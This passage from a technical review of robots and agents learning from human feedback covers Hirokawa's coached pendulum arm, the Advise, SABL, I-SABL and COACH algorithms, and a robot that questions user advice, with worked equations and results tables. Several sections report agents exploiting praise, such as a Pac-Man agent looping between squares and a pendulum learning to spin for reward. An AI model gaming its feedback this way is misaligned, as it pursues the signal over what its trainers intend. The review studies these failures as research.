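Suppose the agent compares two signals, one given just now and one given T seconds ago, which has faded to 37% of its strength. If a state has the value 0.8 in the new distribution and 0.6 in the old one, its reward is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.6 × 0.37, or about 0.22. If another state has the value 0.8 in the new distribution but only 0.01 in the old one, its reward is about 0.004. A single mistaken "good" therefore adds almost nothing. It could still do harm, depending on which signals the agent compares, because a stray signal about a different state would pull the minimum close to 0 everywhere.

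Because the reward fades, silence also has an effect. A TAMER agent does not change its predictions when the trainer says nothing, but here the reward shrinks until the trainer renews it. After a silence of 3T, only 5% is left, so a satisfied trainer who stops commenting would gradually withdraw the reward without meaning to.

The second version works with continuous states and builds the reward function out of smooth bumps:

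r(x) = r_init(x) + Σ wᵢ bᵢ(x)

The function r_init is whatever reward the designer supplied at the start. Each bᵢ is a bump centred on one state of the pendulum, and its weight wᵢ determines its height. When the trainer says "good", the agent works backwards through the n states in the time window, from the latest, xₙ, to the earliest, x₁. For each state xₖ it computes a correction and adjusts the weights:

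δₖ = λⁿ⁻ᵏ R + γ r(xₖ) − r(xₖ₋₁)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α δₖ bᵢ(xₖ)

R is the immediate reward for the praise, α is the learning rate, and λ makes the praise weaker for earlier states. If R is 1, λ is 0.8, the window contains five states, and the reward function is still 0 everywhere, the latest state gets a correction of 1. The earlier states get 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, going back in time, provided the states are far enough apart not to share bumps. The reward function then rises towards the latest state in the window.

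When the feedback is "bad", the agent finds every bump whose centre lies close to a state in the window and sets its weight to 0. It does the same to its estimates of how valuable those states are and of what to do in them, so it goes back to moving at random there. In this version, "bad" can remove earlier praise, but it cannot record that a state is worse than one the trainer has never commented on.

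This does not match Grüneberg and Suzuki's description, in which the agent regards a signal that conflicts with earlier feedback as irrelevant and leaves the reward function unchanged. Hirokawa's first version has a comparison that could do something like this, but the equations for the continuous version have no such comparison, so a "bad" overwrites an earlier "good".

The difference matters when a trainer raises their standards. Suppose they praised small swings in the first few minutes and now say "bad" to the same swings because the arm can do better. An agent that discards contradictory feedback will keep rewarding small swings, while one that erases the earlier reward will stop, as the trainer wanted. But neither rule distinguishes raised standards from mistakes, and if the trainer said "bad" by accident, erasing removes a correct reward that discarding would have kept.

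### Two successful trainers and a spinning pendulum

Hirokawa compared coaching with ordinary reinforcement learning in simulation and on a real arm. Each attempt lasted 30 seconds in the simulations and in the tests with cells.

| Test | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, 720 cells | Never succeeded | Learned to swing the pendulum up |
| Real arm, 180 cells | Never succeeded | Learned to swing the pendulum up |
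| Simulated arm, continuous states, 100 attempts | Never reached the target angle | Large improvement with two of three trainers |
| Real arm, continuous states, 20 attempts | Learned less efficiently | Large improvement |

The reward function also developed as planned. Over 3,000 simulated attempts in the first test, the high-reward region moved from around the hanging position towards the upright one. On the real arm with continuous states, the graph shows upright times of no more than a second per attempt, compared with a scale of 20 seconds in simulation, so the pendulum may have passed through the upright position without staying there.

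The agent did not noticeably improve with the third trainer in the continuous simulation, and the two accounts give different reasons. According to Hirokawa, this trainer mostly praised vigorous upward swings, so the agent learned to spin the pendulum, which made it hard to balance. Grüneberg and Suzuki write that one instructor failed because she gave too many negative signals. If both accounts concern the same person, she may have praised spinning too much and then said "bad" often later in the same session to correct it. Hirokawa reports that trainers used "bad" to weaken the effect of earlier praise.

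The spinning pendulum resembles the robot that circled the table in the previous section, because a coached agent can also benefit from repeatedly passing through a state that the trainer praised as a step toward the goal.

The ordinary agent failed completely, but its reward function rarely rewarded random movement. Hirokawa's earlier test shows that the same kind of agent learns efficiently when an engineer gives it rewards in every position. The experiments therefore show that a trainer can make up for a poor reward function, which is useful when nobody knows how to write a good one, but not that coaching beats a well-designed reward function.

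They also don't show how much the two checks contributed. Hirokawa would have had to compare the full method with a version that accepted every signal to measure this. Grüneberg and Suzuki say that the robot behaves better than agents without "subjective computing", but those agents had no trainer at all, so the comparison can't separate any benefit of checking feedback from the much larger benefit of receiving it.

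### A smile for "good", a frown for "bad"

The second experiment that Grüneberg and Suzuki draw on tested a more natural way to give the signal. Anna Gruebler, Vincent Berenz and Suzuki (2011) trained a humanoid robot to hand red balls to its instructor and throw green ones away. The instructor smiled to confirm what the robot was doing and frowned to correct it, and a wearable device detected these expressions. The robot learned the task and sorted the last two balls without help.

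Hirokawa, who later used a device of this kind, explains that electrodes at the sides of the head pick up facial muscle activity. Software separates the overlapping signals, adds up their strength over 150-millisecond periods, and passes the results to a neural network that recognises the expression, so the trainer doesn't need buttons or a free hand.

The ball-sorting robot used a different learning algorithm from the pendulum arm, so its success is not evidence for or against causality detection or error detection. Grüneberg and Suzuki combine the two studies because both reduce the trainer's reaction to the same two values. In their view, one study shows that a robot can learn from a binary signal, and the other shows that people can give such a signal naturally.

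The sorting robot's designers had decided in advance that a smile meant confirmation and a frown meant correction, and the instructor knew this, so the two expressions were as fixed in meaning as a green and a red button. The robot therefore got no more information from a smile than from a button press, although a smile can be broad or faint, and a person may smile because the robot did well or because it dropped a ball in a funny way.

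### What "self-referential" means

Grüneberg and Suzuki define subjectivity by an agent's relations to itself and to others, an approach that goes back to Immanuel Kant and Johann Gottlieb Fichte. They set aside consciousness, the experiences only the subject has access to, which many philosophers tie to subjectivity. An agent is subjective in Grüneberg and Suzuki's sense if it can operate on its input and decide what to do with it, so that the input does not fully determine what the agent does.

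They find three relations in the coached robot. The first is its direct coupling to the world. When the pendulum falls, the learning algorithm adjusts its values automatically, as in any reinforcement learning agent. The second is a social relation to the trainer, who supplies a "good" or "bad" that the robot cannot alter. The third is the robot's relation to itself. It holds a model of the trainer's evaluation and works on this model before changing its behaviour, which makes the processing self-referential.

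Their idea of autonomy allows the agent to depend on the trainer. Without the trainer's feedback, the agent would have no basis for revising its reward function, though that feedback also restricts what it can conclude.

Grüneberg and Suzuki connect this theory with the program using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's method of levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is a set of features used to describe a system. An accountant may describe a robot by its costs and a mechanic by its joints, and neither description is wrong. Grüneberg and Suzuki describe the coached robot at four levels.

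| Level | What arrives | What happens to it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | A positive or negative reward value | Causality detection and error detection | An updated reward function and new action rules |
| Functional | Feedback that confirms or corrects | The agent finds the target behaviour, compares signals and estimates relevance | The agent processes the feedback |
| Relational | An evaluation from the trainer | The agent relates to its own model of that evaluation | It adjusts its own learning, while the direct coupling to the world continues |
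| Mentalistic | Something the agent is socially receptive to | The agent interprets the feedback | The agent reflects the feedback in its learning |

They also express the links between the levels in symbols. At the relational level, the whole robot becomes

As[ER(F) → Fp] ∧ Ai[F] ∧ Ad.

F is the feedback, ER the estimate of its relevance, and Fp the processing that follows. As stands for the agent's relation to itself, Ai for its relation to the trainer, and Ad for its direct coupling to the world. In the formula, the trainer supplies F, and the agent estimates its relevance and processes it through its relation to itself, while ordinary reinforcement learning goes on at the same time. At the mentalistic level, "interpreting feedback" is As(ER), the relevance estimate seen as part of the agent's relation to itself.

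The symbols link each description at one level to its counterpart at the next. They add no step to the program, and Grüneberg and Suzuki say that their notation follows no particular mathematical standard. They hold that the four descriptions explain one another, and do not treat the algorithm as the real process and the other three levels as loose talk about it.

### Interpretation or only a filter?

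A sceptic can accept everything in the first row of the table and still reject the word "interprets" in the last row. An e-mail filter also compares each new message with a record of earlier ones, then lets it through or blocks it. For the coached robot, the researchers measured the delay, set the time window and wrote the rule for comparing signals. The robot applies that rule, and it seems odd to call this interpretation.

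Grüneberg and Suzuki anticipate much of this. They concede that a system such as a thermostat or a search engine can carry out functions without having anything like a mind. They also expect critics to object that they have imposed mental terms on a machine with no mental abilities, and that the arm does not really make decisions.

They reply that they claim less than these critics suppose. They do not consider the robot a full subject, since it lacks natural language and nobody can hold it morally responsible, and they use mental terms only for the structure of its relations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an event changes the agent's values automatically, whereas the coached agent can intervene in its own learning and withhold a change. They also argue that if engineers build a system according to a philosophical concept and it works better than one without the relevant features, this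 counts in favour of the concept.

The first part of the answer identifies a real difference, since a remote-controlled arm would move as the trainer commands, while the coached arm can receive a "bad" and leave its reward function unchanged. But the practical argument does not help decide whether the robot interprets feedback or filters it, because a good filter would also improve learning. The experiments cannot show that the checks improved learning, because every version of the robot used them. Grüneberg and Suzuki also appeal to an "internal indeterminacy" in how the robot modifies its learning, yet Hirokawa's equations specify a definite procedure for selecting the behaviour and updating the reward. The agent adds random noise to its movements, which affects what the trainer sees but not how the agent treats the feedback.

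For ambiguous feedback, the possible results of the processing matter more than which word describes it. The check described in 2012 lets the agent either use the signal or ignore it. A person interpreting an unclear remark instead considers several possible meanings and looks for evidence to choose between them.

Suppose the arm with the cup receives a "bad" after a fast, high movement near the edge. A coached agent would identify the half-second the feedback referred to, look up earlier verdicts on similar movements, and accept the signal if it agreed with them. It would then treat the whole combination as bad. It would not represent speed, height and the edge as three rival explanations, so it would have no reason to try a slow movement next to find out which one was right.

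This weakness is hard to see in the pendulum task because the state consists of only an angle and a speed of rotation. Once the agent has found the moment the feedback refers to, little doubt remains about what the trainer meant.

### Where the method stops

Hirokawa explicitly assumes that a trainer gives similar signals in similar situations, and error detection depends on this assumption. But the trainers of Cobot and Sophie changed how they gave feedback during training, and some of these changes reflected what the agent had learned. A coached agent would treat such a change as an error.

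On a strict reading of the 2012 description, the first signal about a behaviour also has too much influence. If a trainer presses the wrong button 10% of the time and the agent discards everything that contradicts its record, the first signal would be wrong for one behaviour in ten, and the agent would then reject the correct ones. A majority vote over several signals would avoid most of these errors. In Hirokawa's first version, old signals fade, which would reduce the problem because an early mistake would lose its influence. Later researchers replaced the choice between accepting and discarding signals with statistical models that weigh contradictory ones.

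Grüneberg and Suzuki partly defend discarding contradictory feedback by pointing out that people also learn more easily from clear feedback, and that a learner needs some expertise before contradictory feedback is useful. This describes a beginner fairly, but by the same reasoning the robot remains a beginner, because the method gives it no way to learn more from contradictory feedback as it gains experience.

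Negative signals pose a more basic problem. In a footnote, Grüneberg and Suzuki acknowledge that the robot in the experiment could not process feedback that was mostly negative. They do not explain why, but the eraser rule suggests a reason. If a strict trainer says "bad" to each of the first twenty feeble swings while waiting for a better one, all the weights are still 0, so setting them to 0 changes nothing. After twenty clear signals, the agent has learned nothing because it has no way to store them.

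The feedback also doesn't vary in strength. "Good" adds the same immediate reward R whether the pendulum has swung a little higher than before or stood upright for the first time. The factor λ gives some states more credit than others, but only because of when they occurred. The trainer can't indicate that one success matters more than another, except perhaps by praising it more often.

Hirokawa designed the method for tasks in which the agent can progress smoothly from start to goal, as the pendulum does by swinging higher and higher. If the agent has to reach intermediate goals first, as Sophie had to mix the batter before baking it, a designer would need to split the task into parts and coach each one separately.

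### The problem as stated in 2012, and what followed

In the last paragraph of their conclusion, Grüneberg and Suzuki write that their theory can guide an extension of self-referential processing that would allow the agent "to process ambiguous feedback". They name "social interaction in other modes than binary feedback" as another open question, and add that their account does not rule out more complex abilities, such as the use of natural language.

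Solving the problem of graded feedback need not solve the problem of ambiguous feedback, since a score can be as ambiguous as a plain "bad". Grüneberg and Suzuki do not define ambiguous feedback, propose an algorithm for it, or say how to test whether a robot has handled it correctly. Their closest example is a learner who connects a signal with a different behaviour from the one the trainer meant, which they treat as a problem to be solved by causality detection.

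Hirokawa's dissertation, two years later, uses the term "time-consistency based" estimation of human intention for the method already described. The time window narrows down the behaviour, and the comparison with earlier signals guards against mistakes. The agent estimates which recent states the trainer liked or disliked, but not whether the trainer was comparing the arm with its last attempt, encouraging it to continue, or objecting to one feature of a movement.

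The coached robot used the same time window for every trainer. In his published summary of the dissertation, Hirokawa (2014) notes that trainers differ in their feedback delays and in their strategies, because they disagree about which behaviour deserves a reward. He concludes that a future system should learn these differences from the interaction itself. That would require a model of each trainer, with at least a delay and a strategy that the agent can adjust.

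Gruneberg and Suzuki (2014) developed the philosophical theory further in *An Approach to Subjective Computing*. They again explain subjective intelligence by the interplay of self-referentiality and direct coupling to the world, and argue against locating it in higher-order mental states. The abstract presents this as a way to build more adaptive and flexible robots, but mentions no method for ambiguous or graded feedback.

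Facial expressions were another possible source of feedback, since they vary in strength and people produce them without meaning to teach. Hirokawa proposed using them as real-time feedback for a robot that plays with autistic children, so that it could learn which of its actions a particular child enjoys. In the experiments he reports, however, a person operated the robot by moving the joints of a doll-shaped controller, and a wearable device recorded the children's expressions without the robot learning from them.

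In the recordings that Hirokawa summarises, three autistic children showed less facial muscle activity than two other children did. A robot that treated a faint smile as faint approval could therefore underestimate how much an autistic child was enjoying the game. To avoid this, it would have to learn how strongly each child normally smiles. Even then, the child might be smiling at something other than what the robot had just done.

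Neither the dissertation nor the 2014 article, as described in its abstract, supplies the extension that Grüneberg and Suzuki had called for. The group had shown that an agent can add its own step between receiving a signal and acting on it. To handle an ambiguous signal, that step would need a set of possible meanings and some measure of how likely each one is.

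## 2013–2020: Algorithms that model how the trainer gives feedback

When two signals about the same behaviour conflict, the coached robot keeps one and drops the other. From 2013, researchers replaced this choice with a trainer model, the agent's estimate of how a trainer turns judgements into signals. Given how often a trainer presses the wrong button or says nothing after a good move, the agent can use Bayes' rule to infer her judgement from her signals.

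### Advise: what one extra "right" is worth

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat "right" and "wrong" as labels on the action the agent has just taken. The agent uses these labels as evidence about which action is correct and does not try to collect more of them. Their algorithm, Advise, needs one parameter describing the trainer, the consistency C, which is the probability that a label is correct. They assume that the trainer always knows the correct label and that errors occur only in communicating it to the agent, for example when the trainer's finger slips.

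Suppose the agent has received g "right" labels and b "wrong" labels for an action, and started from even odds. A correct action produces this record with a probability proportional to C^g (1 − C)^b, and an incorrect one with a probability proportional to (1 − C)^g C^b. Bayes' rule compares the two, and everything cancels except the difference d = g − b:

P(right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

| Surplus of "right" labels, d | C = 0.55 | C = 0.7 | C = 0.8 |
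|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

With C = 0.8, two "right" labels and one "wrong" label make the action 80% likely to be correct, regardless of their order. An agent that ignores labels that contradict earlier ones could discard both "right" labels if the "wrong" came first, and an agent that discards the whole conflicting record would learn nothing.

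The formula also gives 0.8 for 40 "right"s and 39 "wrong"s. A trainer with C = 0.8 would label a correct action "right" about 63 times out of 79, so an almost even split is strong evidence that the assumed reliability is wrong. The trainer may be guessing, or the action may be borderline, but Advise cannot account for either possibility because C stays fixed.

Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has only one correct action, so praise for one action counts against the others. Suppose the robot arm has surpluses of 2 for a slow movement, 1 for a medium one and −1 for a fast one. With C = 0.8, each extra "right" multiplies an action's weight by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the weights are 16, 4 and 0.25, which divided by their sum give probabilities of 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. If several movements could be correct, the medium movement's single extra "right" would give it a probability of 0.8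 instead of 0.20.

The agent also learns from a programmed reward, using a form of Q-learning that tracks the uncertainty in each action's value. It uses these values and uncertainties to calculate the probability that each action is best, then multiplies that by the probability from the feedback. If the fast and slow movements have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 from experience, and 0.2 and 0.8 from feedback, the products are 0.14 and 0.24, so the arm moves slowly 63% of the time.

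### Tests with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher so that they could control how often it made errors or gave no feedback. They compared Advise with methods that turn each label into a number. Reward shaping adds the number to the programmed reward, and action biasing adds it to the agent's preference for the action. In the table, 0 means the agent did no better than one without feedback.

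| Simulated teacher | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, never wrong | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Labels half the actions, 80% correctly | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Labels every action, 55% correctly | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

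Advise had the clearest advantage with a perfect teacher, and its performance suffered little with a nearly random one. But the comparison favours Advise, because Griffith and colleagues gave it the teacher's true reliability while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. They acknowledge that other settings might have worked better for those methods. When they varied the number that action biasing assigns to a label, large values suited a consistent teacher and small values suited an inconsistent one. A designer who uses action biasing must therefore also make an assumption about the teacher's reliability, but cannot state it as a probability.

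One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that Advise also turns labels into values, since it counts them. The agent does use the count as a number, but only to estimate whether an action is correct. It does not add up future counts, so it gains nothing by walking in circles to collect praise. The reward-shaping agent could get stuck this way in Pac-Man, moving back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came.

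Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong estimates of C, the teacher's reliability. When the teacher was 80% reliable and the agent assumed 55%, it learned almost as if it had no teacher. Assuming 100% sped up learning in these two games, although the agent then treats a single extra positive or negative label as proof that an action is right or wrong. They warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare and later labels seldom correct a mistake.

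### Twenty-six people judge Pac-Man

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested Advise with human feedback, because a simulated teacher makes only the errors that its designer programs. Twenty-six volunteers watched recorded Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The agent then used their labels while it played 1,000 games, with C set to 0.7 for every volunteer.

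The agent scored higher with human teachers than with a simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy, although the researchers had expected the opposite. On one board, it averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with the simulated teacher and 462 with people. On the other, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated teacher had marked good moves as bad because they were not part of its strategy, whereas people could approve of several strategies. This version of Advise also evaluated each action separately, so it could treat more than one as correct.

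The result supports the idea that labels from ordinary people can improve learning even with only a rough estimate of how reliable those people are. But the volunteers judged recordings and never saw the learner improve, so they had no chance to raise their standards or lose interest in behaviour it had already mastered.

In a footnote, Cederborg and colleagues also point out that the formula treats every error as independent, though someone who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. If a volunteer misunderstands a rule and calls the same good move "bad" ten times, the formula with C = 0.7 puts the probability that the move is right at about 0.0002, even though the ten labels contain little more evidence than the first one.

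Griffith and colleagues leave estimating C during learning to future work. One simple approach would be to compare repeated labels of the same action. Two such labels agree with probability C² + (1 − C)², which is 0.68 for C = 0.8. A C of 0.2 would produce the same agreement, so an agent that observed 68% agreement could infer that C is 0.8 only if it assumed that the trainer does better than chance. In the record with 40 "right"s and 39 "wrong"s, only about half of the pairs agree, so the estimate would fall to about 0.5.

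This method measures whether the trainer is consistent, so it would rate the volunteer who misunderstood the rule as perfectly reliable. The agent can detect that error only with information from outside the feedback, such as a programmed reward.

### What silence means depends on the trainer

Advise learns nothing about the trainer's judgement from an action she doesn't label. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, noticed that this can waste information. Silence suggests a mistake if the trainer praises nearly every good action, but a correct action if she mostly gives feedback on mistakes.

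Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), describes a trainer by three probabilities. She misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action she judges right, and with probability μ⁻ after one she judges wrong. The probability of silence is therefore

(1 − ε) μ⁺ + ε μ⁻ if the action is right, and

ε μ⁺ + (1 − ε) μ⁻ if it is wrong.

Take a trainer who is silent after 90% of the actions she judges right and 10% of those she judges wrong, and who misjudges 5% of actions. Silence follows a right action with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and a wrong one with probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. From even odds, a silence raises the probability that the action was right to

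0.86 / (0.86 + 0.14) = 0.86.

| Trainer's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | P(right) after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly speaks up about mistakes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Mostly praises good actions | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Comments on nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Says almost nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

In all four rows, an explicit "good" would raise the probability to 0.95. The trainer's habits affect only the meaning of silence.

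SABL's model does not account for a trainer who has stopped watching. Suppose the trainer in the first row is looking away 20% of the time, whatever the agent does. Silence then follows a right action with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.86 = 0.888 and a wrong one with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.312, so silence raises the probability that the action was right only to 0.74. If she leaves the room, SABL will keep treating each silence as further evidence that the agent acted correctly.

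Loftin and colleagues classified what people did in two online studies:

| Strategy | Explicit feedback | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Usually after right actions only | 125 |
| Balanced | Usually after both right and wrong actions | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually after wrong actions only | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually after neither | 3 |

The 2014 paper calls these 227 cases participants, but the two studies had only 169 users in total. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), a longer account, counts them as training sessions, which fits the smaller number of users because one person could train several agents.

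More than half of the sessions were reward-focused, so silence would usually have indicated a mistake. However, many users came from dog-training forums and may have brought their training habits. According to the longer account, dog trainers have found that using only rewards has fewer unintended side effects than punishing unwanted behaviour.

The Pac-Man experiment seems to suggest the opposite. Volunteers were silent after 30% of actions on average, and the agent learned better when the researchers counted silence as "good". This held even when they had told volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the recorded play was better than random, and labelling every recorded action "good" worked better than labelling every one "bad". The benefit may therefore have come from the quality of the recorded play, not from what the volunteers meant by silence.

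A designer also cannot simply tell trainers what silence should mean. When Cederborg and colleagues told volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, the average score fell from 462 to 447 on one board and from 413 to 371 on the other. Telling another group that silence meant the action could have been better hardly changed the scores.

### Learning a trainer's habits during training

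An agent usually does not know a new trainer's habits, so I-SABL (Inferring SABL) estimates them while learning the behaviour. The agent first learns from explicit feedback which actions are probably right in some situations. It can then check how often the trainer was silent after those actions and after the alternatives, and use these frequencies to interpret silence in other situations.

For each action, the algorithm computes a score:

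score = α × (number of "good"s − number of "bad"s) + β × number of silences

If the trainer's habits are known, α is the logarithm of (1 − ε)/ε, and β is the logarithm of the probability of silence after a right action divided by its probability after a wrong one. For a trainer who mostly speaks up about mistakes, α is about 2.94 and β about 1.82, so two silences outweigh one "bad". For a trainer who mostly praises, β is −1.82. I-SABL isn't given these habits, so it averages over the possible values of μ⁺ and μ⁻, giving more weight to those that better fit the record. It then chooses the actions with the highest scores, recalculates the weights for those choices, and repeats until the choices stop changing.

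In the online studies, users taught an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points, and the dog had to run up, down, left or right to meet it. The first study compared SABL with a TAMER-like method that ignores silence and a Cobot-like method that counts it as a reward of 0. SABL learned the complete task in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for the other two.

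That difference is little evidence about the role of silence, because the researchers had set both μ⁺ and μ⁻ to 0.1, and with equal values silence doesn't favour any action. SABL's success must have come from other differences, such as treating feedback as evidence that could be wrong and using only the last signal after each action, which let users correct a slip.

The second study tested the use of silence more directly. I-SABL learned the complete task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two took about equally long to get half or three-quarters of the responses right, and I-SABL did better only after that. One would expect this if the agent needs some clear feedback before it can work out a trainer's habits.

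*Learning Something from Nothing*, a related paper on such strategies, states that drawing conclusions from silence requires the trainer to keep to a consistent strategy. Yet Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that trainers may change strategy in response to the agent. Suppose a trainer praises an action ten times and then stops because the agent has obviously learned it. If the agent keeps treating her as a trainer who mostly praises, each silence lowers the score by 1.82, and seventeen silences cancel out the praise. I-SABL can revise its estimate of the trainer's habits, but it fits one pair of habits to the whole record, so it can't represent a trainer who praised while the agent was learning and fell silent once she was satisfied.

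### The same step after different behaviour

A trainer's standard can change along with her use of silence. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on how the learner usually behaves. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk quickly to a yellow square without crossing the green ones. After each step, they moved a slider between −50 and +50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

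The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, one group of participants saw the dog walk straight across the green squares, another saw it take a mediocre route that avoided the squares but included a detour, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third and last round, every participant saw the mediocre route.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the first step of round 3 | Median |
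|---|---|---|
| Bad (the dog improved) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Mediocre (the dog stayed the same) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (the dog got worse) | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was identical and all three groups had watched two rounds, so neither the step's quality alone nor tiredness can explain why one group tended to praise it and the other two to criticise it. This is stronger evidence that trainers' standards change than the decline in Cobot's feedback was.

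MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage, an action's value minus the agent's average, as a model of such feedback. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the agent picks the worst 80% of the time and the middle one 20%, its average is 1, so the middle action's advantage is 4. Once the agent picks the best 80% of the time and the middle one 20%, its average is 9 and the middle action's advantage is −4.

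| Action | Worth | Advantage with an average of 1 | Advantage with an average of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | −1 | −9 |
| Middle | 5 | +4 | −4 |
| Best | 10 | +9 | +1 |

A trainer can therefore praise the middle action early and criticise it later without contradicting herself. With Advise, twenty early "right"s and twenty later "wrong"s would cancel out, leaving the estimated probability that the action is optimal at 0.5, although every signal was accurate when she gave it.

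The dog experiment fits this model only partly. When the dog repeats its usual detour, the step has an advantage of about 0, but participants gave it −18.3 on average. The model also predicts the harshest feedback for the dog that got worse, but that dog's mean feedback was milder than the unchanged dog's, though not significantly. Participants evidently took past behaviour into account, but many also seem to have compared the detour with the best route.

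*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), by Mark Ho, Littman, Cushman and Austerweil, asks whether people use rewards and punishments as reinforcement or as communication. A trainer who uses rewards as reinforcement has to make sure that the learner cannot earn more by repeating a mistake, while one who uses them to communicate only has to show which step was good and expects the learner to understand. MacGlashan and colleagues cite the paper among the studies that found that agents often fall into loops when they treat feedback as a reward.

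### COACH: letting the trainer replace the critic

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. In COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the trainer's feedback takes the place of the critic. After action a in state s draws feedback f, the agent changes the parameters θ of its policy by

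Δθ = α ∇π(s, a) f / π(s, a)

Here α is the learning rate, and the gradient ∇π(s, a) points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The agent tries rare actions less often, so it divides by the action's probability to avoid learning too little from them.

In the simplest case, the agent keeps a numerical preference for each action and converts these preferences into probabilities. After the agent takes an action, that action's preference changes by α f (1 − π). Suppose a slow and a fast movement are equally likely, α is 0.05, and the agent moves slowly and receives an f of +1. The slow movement's preference rises by 0.025, the fast one's falls by the same amount, and the probability of moving slowly rises from 0.5 to about 0.51. If f is 0, the preferences don't change, so a trainer can stop praising a behaviour without weakening it.

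"Convergent" refers to a mathematical guarantee that the agent's policy approaches a local optimum (a policy that small changes cannot improve) if the feedback equals the advantage on average. The guarantee still holds if the trainer's feedback is shifted by any amount that is the same for every action in a given state.

The agent therefore does not always have to know the trainer's standard. Suppose a trainer judges the three actions against perfection and gives them −10, −5 and 0. When the agent picks the worst action 80% of the time and the middle one 20%, the average feedback is −9. Subtracting this average gives −1, +4 and +9, which are exactly the actions' advantages. A single −5 makes the middle action less likely for the moment, but the agent receives −10 for the worst action more often, so the middle action becomes more likely on average. The negative feedback for the unchanged dog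 could therefore be compatible with the guarantee.

The proof requires the differences between the scores to reflect how much the actions differ in value under the agent's current policy. A trainer with two buttons can at best indicate whether an action's advantage is positive or negative. Even with a slider, she would need to know the policy, which MacGlashan and colleagues point out she can only estimate by watching the agent.

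"Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback" compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER in a small grid world, using three kinds of simulated feedback. Q-learning did best when feedback worked like a programmed reward that appeared mainly at the goal. TAMER did slightly better than COACH when a correct step always earned the same praise. COACH did best when feedback followed the advantage, whereas TAMER failed to improve in 29% of its trials. Each method worked best with the kind of feedback it was designed for, and none inferred which kind it was receiving.

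### Five behaviours on a small robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot with a camera, which chose a movement every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a game controller that could send −1, +1 or +4. The algorithm linked each signal to the movement about 0.2 seconds before it and gave gradually less credit to earlier movements. For a +1 or −1, the credit halved with every 0.45 seconds further back. For a +4, it halved only with every four minutes or so, which let the trainer reward a whole sequence at once.

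The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. For one of them, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave feedback of +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons.

MacGlashan and colleagues trace one of TAMER's failures to the way it predicts feedback. In a test designed to show this, the trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. If the predictions were 3 for staying and 2 for moving, for example, a reward of 1 would be less than the 3 predicted for staying. With a step size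 of 0.75, that prediction would fall to 1.5, below the prediction for moving. With COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the behaviour more likely.

The robot test shows that COACH can learn quickly from a camera image and a few buttons. It provides little evidence about ordinary trainers, because the only trainer was a co-author who knew the algorithm and deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved.

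### A robot that questions advice

None of these trainer models can tell from feedback alone that a trainer is consistently wrong. An agent with a programmed reward has a second source of information. In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020) let a robot use that reward to question people's input. Users could reject a movement the robot had announced and, in some tests, could also suggest another or rate the movement afterwards.

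Koert and colleagues' robot keeps two tables. One contains action-values learned from the programmed reward. The other records human feedback, adding 1 to an action's score for each suggestion or positive rating and subtracting 1 for each rejection or negative rating. The robot follows its own values with probability β, which the researchers call its self-confidence. Otherwise, it follows the feedback table if that table favours an action. When a user suggests something that the robot's values do not support, the robot also questions the suggestion with probability β and offers an alternative, but the user can still insist.

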